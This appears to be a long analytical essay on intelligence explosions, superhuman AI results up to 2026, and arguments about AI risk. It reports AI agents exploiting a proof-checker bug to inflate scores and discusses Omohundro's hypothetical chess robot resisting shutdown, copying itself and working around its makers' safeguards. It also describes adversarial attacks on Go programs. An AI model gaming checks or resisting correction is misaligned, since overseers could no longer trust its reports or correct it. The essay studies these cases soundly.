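Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. If the system does its own designing, its optimization power might rise in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Bostrom gets faster growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Intelligence then increases at a rate proportional to I², which corresponds to r = 2. In his example, it grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

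### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks all such forecasts need much better evidence than anyone has given, because very fast growth rarely lasts. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the world's population and found that the curve would reach infinity by 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

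Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, only by increasing its research effort eighteenfold. This undermines Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance, which assumes that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. He adds that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make.

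The chip figures look less discouraging if researchers are programs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, investment grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies to 11.25. At that rate, a company could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year, an increase that took the chip industry 43 years. The extra researchers would only help with the thinking part of research, since they would still have to run experiments.

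Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue more directly that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that r may be above 1. They consider AI systems that do all AI research and improve only software, with no additional chips. They base their conclusion on evidence of how quickly past research effort has improved algorithms.

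The growth figures that Genewein and colleagues collect show how sensitive estimates of r are to their inputs. In Jones's model with steady growth, r is above 1 if efficiency has been growing faster than research effort. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, r is above 1 as long as research effort has grown less than threefold a year. It may well have, if effort mainly means researchers. But experiments also need computing, and the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If total research effort grew that fast, r would be below 1. A newer estimate puts the efficiency gain at sixfold a year, which would bring r back above 1. Whether r is above 1 therefore depends on which efficiency estimate is right and on whether the chips that run experiments count as research effort. Whether chips count matters a great deal because a software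 explosion would multiply only the researchers.

Another of Thorstad's objections concerns bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Eth and Davidson examine two likely bottlenecks. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often requires costly experiments. They point out that better algorithms have already made both training and experiments more efficient, so the slow parts might speed up along with the rest. That is plausible for training runs and experiments on a computer, but less so for building a chip factory. But Ord observes that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would produce a decade of progress every year.

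Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips that do more in the same area are harder to keep cool. A software explosion avoids these limits at first because it uses existing chips, but software has limits of its own. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes the distance to those software limits in its model, along with the initial speed-up from automation, the diminishing returns from researchers working in parallel, and r.

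Finally, Thorstad argues that extra computing power makes machines only slightly more intelligent. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet nobody would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The chess and Go results depend on the scale used, since Elo ratings are logarithmic, but the weather results are harder to explain that way. Thorstad's argument does not rule out a labour explosion, which needs only more researchers, not more intelligent ones.

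The two sides also defend and attack different claims. The singularity hypothesis Thorstad criticises requires accelerating growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the singularity* (2025) answers the sceptics with philosophical and empirical arguments, but the hypothesis it defends is that rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This could be true even if the version Thorstad criticises is false. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes roughly this position. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety.

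### Ord's theorem

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish designing, training and testing its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular (reaching infinity in a finite time).

Even without separate steps, growth can be faster than exponential and never become infinite. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date. The equation with A^r doesn't include this kind of growth, because any r above 1 leads to a singularity. Ord finds only a narrow range of such growth in the continuous case, but it is the normal case when improvement comes in steps.

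If every loop takes a year, only ten loops fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite, however enormous the gains. Ord's theorem says that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite period.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

Very large gains can't make up for loops that shorten too slowly. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n years, so the loops last a year, six months, four months and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each loop multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is finite, and adding just 1/n to A in each loop is enough for a singularity.

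A more ordinary case shows what this means in practice. Suppose each loop makes a system 1.5 times as capable. Seventeen loops multiply its capability by 985 and eighteen by 1,478, so a thousandfold rise takes eighteen loops. How long this takes depends entirely on the generation time:

| Length of the loops | Time for a thousandfold rise | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months every time | 18 years | Growth continues at 1.5-fold a year |
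| 12 months at first, then halving to a minimum of 1 month | About 3 years | Growth continues at about 130-fold a year |
| 12 months at first, then halving without a minimum | Just under 2 years | Capability becomes infinite at 2 years |

The last row is very unrealistic, because the system would have to design, train and test a successor during an eighteenth loop lasting four minutes. But in the middle row, growth never becomes infinite, and capability reaches the same level only about a year later. So whether growth would ever become infinite hardly matters to someone who wants to know when machines will be a thousand times as capable.

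Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. A system can take just seconds to rewrite its *scaffold*, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, but such changes soon run out if the model stays the same. Improving a model's main training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

He therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to have several phases. Progress is exponential while humans do the research. As AI takes over, the loops get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Eventually it slows and levels off. This sequence assumes that every loop brings the same percentage gain until near the end, which Thorstad doubts.

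### Fast growth that stops low

How high the curve rises is a separate matter from how steep it is. Ord lists six ceilings that might stop it:

- the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner can't know or do everything;
- the limits on what intelligence can achieve with the available resources (our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching others takes a long time);
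- the limits of a type of hardware, because the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows;
- the limits of a type of algorithm, because the best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power;
- the limits of training data, which leave out much of what people know but never put into words;
- earlier limits that come from the system that began the process.

Only the first of these is a limit on minds in general. An explosion that ended at one of the others might stop well short of superintelligence. In the example with a one-month minimum, a ceiling at ten times the starting level would stop the growth after about two years. Until then, it could look like the start of an endless explosion. A system that improved at a steady 1.5-fold a year would be a million times as capable after 35 years if it met no ceiling. Minds far above ours therefore don't require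 singular growth, or even loops that get shorter.

Minds far more intelligent than humans may not require self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence: running it on far more computing power, inventing new kinds of AI, combining many systems into a collective, and recursive self-improvement. Several could happen together, and a collective might reach superintelligence even if self-improvement stalled.

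Genewein and colleagues also think a system can improve itself in ways other than changing its own code. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi with a fixed design. It played against itself, searched for better moves than its network first suggested, and trained the network on the results. Systems could also divide up their work, as people did when some could study full-time because others grew the food. They think it is unclear how much specialisation would help AI, since today's groups of AI systems gain mostly from working in parallel.

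The seven frictions they identify affect growth in different ways:

| Friction | How it would limit growth | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Smaller gains per loop | Simulations, practice and data that AI systems generate |
| Money, chips or energy can't keep up | Smaller gains per loop | Income from AI; more efficient systems |
| Neural networks are the wrong kind of system | A ceiling | New kinds of AI, which present systems may help to find |
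| Research gets harder | Smaller gains per loop | More and better artificial researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts | A ceiling for each system, or slower loops | Learning from experiments; collectives |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability | Gains that aren't real | Automatic tests; open-ended scientific goals |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Longer loops, or a halt | Economic and military competition |

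The fifth is a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors. Today's models learn mainly from concepts humans have already formed. A model that had learned only from texts written before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Nobody has run that test, and no human of the time could have arrived at the theory either, so the example doesn't show that machines are worse than people at forming new concepts. If Lerchner is right, machines would have to find new concepts by experimenting on the world, and the loops could run no faster than those experiments.

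A failure of measurement could be harder to notice. A self-improving system needs to test whether each change is an improvement, and if the test is flawed, the system may get better at exploiting the flaw. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating to the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop it. Scores can therefore rise quickly while ability stays the same, and the problem gets worse once the systems are too capable for people to check their answers.

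### What an explosion would look like from inside a laboratory

Weak versions of the self-improvement loop already exist. AI systems help write research code and plan experiments. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found improvements to chip circuits and faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

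Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic suggests how both things can be true. If writing code took 40% of the time in a research project and AI made it instantaneous, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the total time, including time spent waiting for experiments. Removing the last few bottlenecks makes the most difference. Research would go ten times as fast if AI removed 90% of the time, and a hundred times as fast if it removed 99%. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence that later speed-ups will be modest.

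Ord gives a more general reason why little can be inferred from present growth rates. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the gains and generation times, so no finite series of measurements can settle it. A capability that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would be growing faster than exponentially, but if its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would never become infinite. Real measurements of intelligence are also too noisy to distinguish borderline cases.

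He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and the later stage in which it learns from tasks with checkable answers. If these times stopped getting shorter, that would be a sign that growth was settling into an ordinary exponential, though shorter times wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun.

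## What superhuman machines have shown, since 2016

Some machines have already surpassed the best humans at particular tasks. They give more direct evidence about how far ability can exceed the human level than models of self-improvement do, because those models describe machines that nobody has built yet. The clearest early cases come from board games, where it is easy to tell which player is better.

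### Go without human teachers

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It had first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

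A sceptic could have said that AlphaGo merely refined what people had worked out over more than two thousand years. AlphaGo Zero, its successor of 2017, rules this out. It was given only the rules, began with random moves and learned entirely by playing itself. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind's paper on the program, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gives these Elo ratings:

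| Program | Elo rating | Learned from human games? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, as it played Lee in 2016 | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games in a row against professionals | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 5,185 | No |

On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so the 1,446 points between the first program and the last imply odds of about 4,000 to one. Nobody has played enough games to test such odds directly, and the ratings come mostly from games between programs. The smaller gap of 327 points between AlphaGo Zero and Master is easier to check. It implies about 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

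AlphaGo Zero passed the human level at Go within days, using the same method throughout. If that level were a natural stopping point, the program should have had trouble getting past it. In Go, at least, the human level was just the point that people had reached. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself, which nobody can do in medicine or politics.

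### How much room a task leaves

Games also have the ceiling that Hutter described, perfect play, and in checkers the best human was already close to it. Marion Tinsley lost only a handful of games in about forty years, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If a champion draws 90 of 100 games against the best possible opponent and loses the other 10, the champion scores 45%. That corresponds to a gap of only 35 Elo points, so no machine could do better than that against this champion.

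The best chess programs are rated hundreds of points above the best humans, but when they play each other from the normal starting position, nearly all their games end in draws. Organisers of computer tournaments therefore make them start from unbalanced positions. The draws suggest that the programs are approaching the limit of how well chess can be played, although nobody has proved where that limit is.

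For some tasks, people can measure exactly how much room for improvement remains. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his could be improved by at most 69 units, or less than 0.01 percent. In May 2004, after a computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine, they proved that his route was already the shortest possible, so even a far more intelligent mind could not improve on it.

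Nobody has a comparable bound for scientific research or for running a company. The games show that the gap between human performance and the best possible varies greatly from task to task, so even knowing the gap precisely for Go would do little to help us estimate it for other tasks.

### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and her colleagues tested whether people can learn what a far stronger machine has discovered. They used chess and AlphaZero, another self-taught program.

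AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so that positions where the concept matters lie further along it. To find advanced concepts, they took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another program. They also discarded those they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, using 17,184 positions from each.

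Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, then worked through puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They first tried a set without help, then saw AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles shown in all three phases |
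|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where it would provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king's shelter, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on that concept, but solved two of four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

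The numbers are small. Each player attempted 12 or 16 puzzles in each phase, and the four players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The fourth player got just one more puzzle right. All four saw the solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved from practice alone, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. But the players sometimes named AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

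The study supports a modest version of Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever can be understood. In this version, people can understand some ideas that humans hadn't found, once a machine shows them. The study can't establish the full version, because the researchers had already removed the concepts they couldn't teach to another program. The grandmasters also still missed more than half of the new puzzles, and a machine can remain far ahead of people who learn ideas from it.

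### Losing to bad Go

Superhuman Go programs also have weaknesses that no professional had found. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well.

In the most effective method, called a cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

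KataGo would beat the best professionals in normal games, the attacker beats KataGo, and a competent human would presumably beat the attacker, since it plays badly. A single ranking of ability, such as Elo, can't represent such a circle.

KataGo's developers had an obvious remedy, which was to train it against the attack. Wang and his colleagues found that the weakness remained even after such training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three repairs:

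- training on positions that people had constructed to contain the attack;
- repeated rounds of training, in which the defender learned to resist one attacker and then faced a new one;
- replacing the neural network with one of a different design.

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old cyclic one. The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples of the trap without learning what they had in common. Go should have been a favourable case for defence, because the programs are very strong and the game is narrow and already adversarial.

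The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because an attacker can play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as it likes, and KataGo doesn't learn from its defeats. Nobody can do this to a human champion, who might also have hidden weaknesses but would probably adapt after losing a few games in the same way. That ability to adapt is still a real human advantage. KataGo's failures are a clear case of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, and they show that a system can be far better than humans on average without being better in every situation.

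### Tests with a top mark

Researchers judge more general systems mostly by human-written tests, and machines have been reaching top scores on them very quickly.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments, while the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The difference of 37 percentage points came from the harness, so the score doesn't measure the model alone.

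FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the corrections dealt with errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath as a whole.

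A test like this can show that a machine has caught up with the people who wrote the test, but not how far ahead of them it is. A system that barely solves every problem gets the same 100% as one that could solve them all easily. And if 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores only 97%, and a machine that scores higher must have matched some of the errors.

One way around the problem is to use questions that nobody has answered. The top score then no longer depends on what people can already do, but someone still has to check the answers. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of Paul Erdős's questions. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had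 found solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

### New mathematics

Within a year the claims had become much more substantial. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down within a finite time in a case where an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

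Experts had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved, and mathematicians were already close. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denied. It is therefore hard to tell from this result how much a machine can do beyond what people were about to do themselves.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had computer-checkable proofs in Lean. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs no computer has checked.

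Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish its failures, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody can work out a success rate. If the model attempted 3,000 groups of questions, 372 successes would be about 12%, but if it attempted 9,000, they would be about 4%. A system that succeeds 4% of the time can still be extremely useful, but a list of only its successes makes it look more capable than it is.

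Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Trying every possibility for a formula with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of papers relied on it to argue that other problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows.

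With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring an unknown constant factor, the exponent falls to half of n only when n, the number of variables, reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The algorithm therefore makes no practical difference yet. The result matters here because some supposed limits on what any computer can do are only conjectures that people find convincing, and a machine has now apparently overturned one of them.

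A machine may also have proved a limit on efficient calculation. In November the same two companies published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 which implies that some mathematical expressions are easy to define but cannot be calculated efficiently using arithmetic operations. If the proofs are right, this limit applies to superintelligent machines as much as to us.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

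The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as they could be. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces part of his announcement. Alpöge chose the direction and the analogy to pursue, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

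He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. A person who read one line every two seconds for eight hours a day would need more than three years to get through it. The next day, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it. They had checked four things:

1. The library's statement of the hypothesis is correct, which experts had already confirmed.
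2. The code runs without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement, according to two comparison tools.
4. Every step is valid, according to several checking programs written in different languages.

People had to understand only the statement, which is short, because the checking programs verified the proof. This lets people verify work they can't follow, but only if they can state the question exactly in a formal language, which they can't do for most questions in medicine or politics.

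Human review of these results has been much slower than machine checking. By early December 2026 the position was as follows:

| Result | Checked by computer | Checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Yes, according to OpenAI | Mathematicians believe it is correct but find it hard to read |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | About 42% of the main results | In part; three withdrawn and 14 revised |
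| Exponential Time Hypothesis false | Yes | An independent group is reviewing it; two researchers have written simpler proofs |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Yes, with several independent programs | No full independent review; no serious error found |
| VP ≠ VNP | Yes; three independent programs checked Anthropic's proof | No full review documented |

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication of a proof, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

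### Whether the proofs are beyond us

Nobody understood the Riemann proof when it appeared. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This can look like a sign of a mind working at a level that people can't reach.

Much of the difficulty came from unnecessary material. Alpöge admitted that the code contained a lot of it, and that he had been joking when he said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. At two seconds a line, reading it would take just over five eight-hour days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the main argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o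 99,6 %*, though some of the intermediate results still lack a readable proof. People also wrote simpler versions of the argument against the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days.

The proofs therefore look more like AlphaZero's chess ideas than like something people could never understand. People didn't find them first, but can probably learn them with help. A machine could have found them by searching faster and more widely than we do, without a new kind of thought. A new kind of thought is still possible, since Alpöge describes steps by Claude that astonished him, and an idea can be simple to follow after someone else has had it.

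In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) object that such results aren't full proofs, because people should be able to share and understand a proof, and gain insight from it. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from a proof. But if the formal checks are sound, the theorem is true whether or not the 17 million lines are called a proof, and a performance-based definition of superintelligence would count finding them as an achievement.

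Solving the Riemann Hypothesis also removes one doubt about the earlier successes, which is that a company trying thousands of problems may solve only those that happen to suit machines. People had named the Riemann Hypothesis as a test long in advance, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Alpöge's guidance makes the solution a joint achievement, however, and months earlier Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared an unfinished proof of about 900 pages, written without AI. If his proof works, people were closer to solving the problem than most experts thought.

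Most experts had misjudged how soon the problem would be solved. Terence Tao suggested 2050 about five weeks before the announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. If experts can't tell how hard an open problem is for a machine, they can't use its solution to measure how far the machine surpasses people. A problem may go unsolved for 167 years because it needs a much better mind, or because it needs a combination of existing ideas that nobody had time to try.

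### From mathematics to everything else

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) points out that coding, mathematics and weather forecasting all offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers. He contrasts them with curing cancer, which requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. He expects the value of extra intelligence to fall, because people apply it first where feedback is best and the harder cases remain.

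His distinction explains the pattern of results well, but the boundary can move. Journals may take years to review a long proof, whereas Lean can check one within a day. Better simulations and automated laboratories might speed up feedback in other fields, though a five-year survival study will still take at least five years.

Performance is uneven even within mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of OpenAI's manuscripts as "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The model evidently couldn't always explain its results well. Claude also did badly at forecasting its own success, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within 40 days. Human forecasters were wrong too, but Claude's forecast does not suggest superhuman judgement.

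Genewein and colleagues expect AI to keep improving unevenly, with abilities that are "jagged" compared with ours. Their test for superintelligence is the contest against tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and the tools of 2010, and Alpöge and Claude arguably came close to passing it on the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years, though never with so many people or such coordination, while the 20 steps that Alpöge listed took about six weeks. But a human, Alpöge, chose the direction, and he and Claude could use mathematics published since 2010. A superintelligence would also have to win on virtually every other task, including those where nobody can specify a correct answer in advance.

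## What the answer means for the risk

A machine that surpassed people at virtually everything would not be dangerous for that reason alone. People would lose control to it only if all of the following were true:

1. The machine pursues goals, which means that it makes and carries out plans to bring about certain outcomes.
2. Those outcomes, or the ways of reaching them, conflict with what people want.
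3. The machine is powerful enough to prevail.
4. People fail to notice and correct the problem in time.

Whether a machine has goals depends little on how much more intelligent it is than us. A chess program chooses moves in order to win, while a much more capable system that only predicted the shapes of proteins might plan nothing. The machine's power and our chance of correcting it depend much more on the gap in intelligence, because people might not even notice what a vastly more intelligent machine was doing. Philosophers disagree most about whether the machine's goals would conflict with ours. If greater intelligence brings better values, a larger gap would make the machine safer.

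### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the opposing view the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill serves any end equally well. A program that finds the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route away from a bank robbery. So a superintelligence could have the only final goal of calculating digits of pi, or of counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

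Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim and then use a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem likelier than the arguments show. Bostrom does go a little beyond possibility. He thinks it would be technically easier to build a machine that cares only about pi than one with human-like values. That was more plausible in 2012 than it is now, because today's language models are trained on human writing and pick up a good deal of human morality from it, though it is hard to tell how deeply this morality is ingrained.

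### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

A goal that is harmless in itself can still lead to conflict. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that a powerful enough chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its makers designed it very carefully (*AGI-08 Talk*, transcript, 2009).

Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games, and it expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. A plan to prevent the shutdown that has a one-in-ten chance of working would gain it 100 wins on average. The robot will therefore choose the plan over doing nothing, even if it has no fear of death, unless the attempt would lose it more wins than that. By similar reasoning, it would gain from copying itself, acquiring more computing power and stopping anyone from changing its goal, since a robot that no longer cared about chess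 would win fewer games.

Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a small goal can give an agent reason to use a lot of resources. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could count them again to make sure. If each count removed nine tenths of its remaining doubt, the doubt would shrink from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01% but never reach zero. As long as it gave up nothing it cared about by counting, the machine would always have a reason to use more resources on another check.

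Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of positions it searches. With more computing power, the program could look further ahead in the game, but it would never consider the electricity supply. This is right about chess programs, and it means the argument for basic AI drives applies only to a system that plans in the real world, understands that people can switch it off, and cares about results beyond the time when they might do so. An assistant that plans a trip across several websites may meet the first two conditions, but if it cares only about finishing the task within the hour, it has little reason to seek lasting power.

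Designers could also build in safeguards against these tendencies. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He doubts that simple barriers would be enough, because a capable machine would treat them as problems to solve. For example, if its makers gave it a revulsion at changing its own code, it might build a second machine to run the changed code. A cleverer machine would find more ways around any given barrier, so the size of the gap between its intelligence and ours starts to matter here.

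### Whether a wiser machine would choose better goals

Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But if Kant's followers are right that reason makes beings more moral, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips might see that they are not worth a human life and change that goal.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this into an objection to the standard argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first it means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, and in the second it means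 *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

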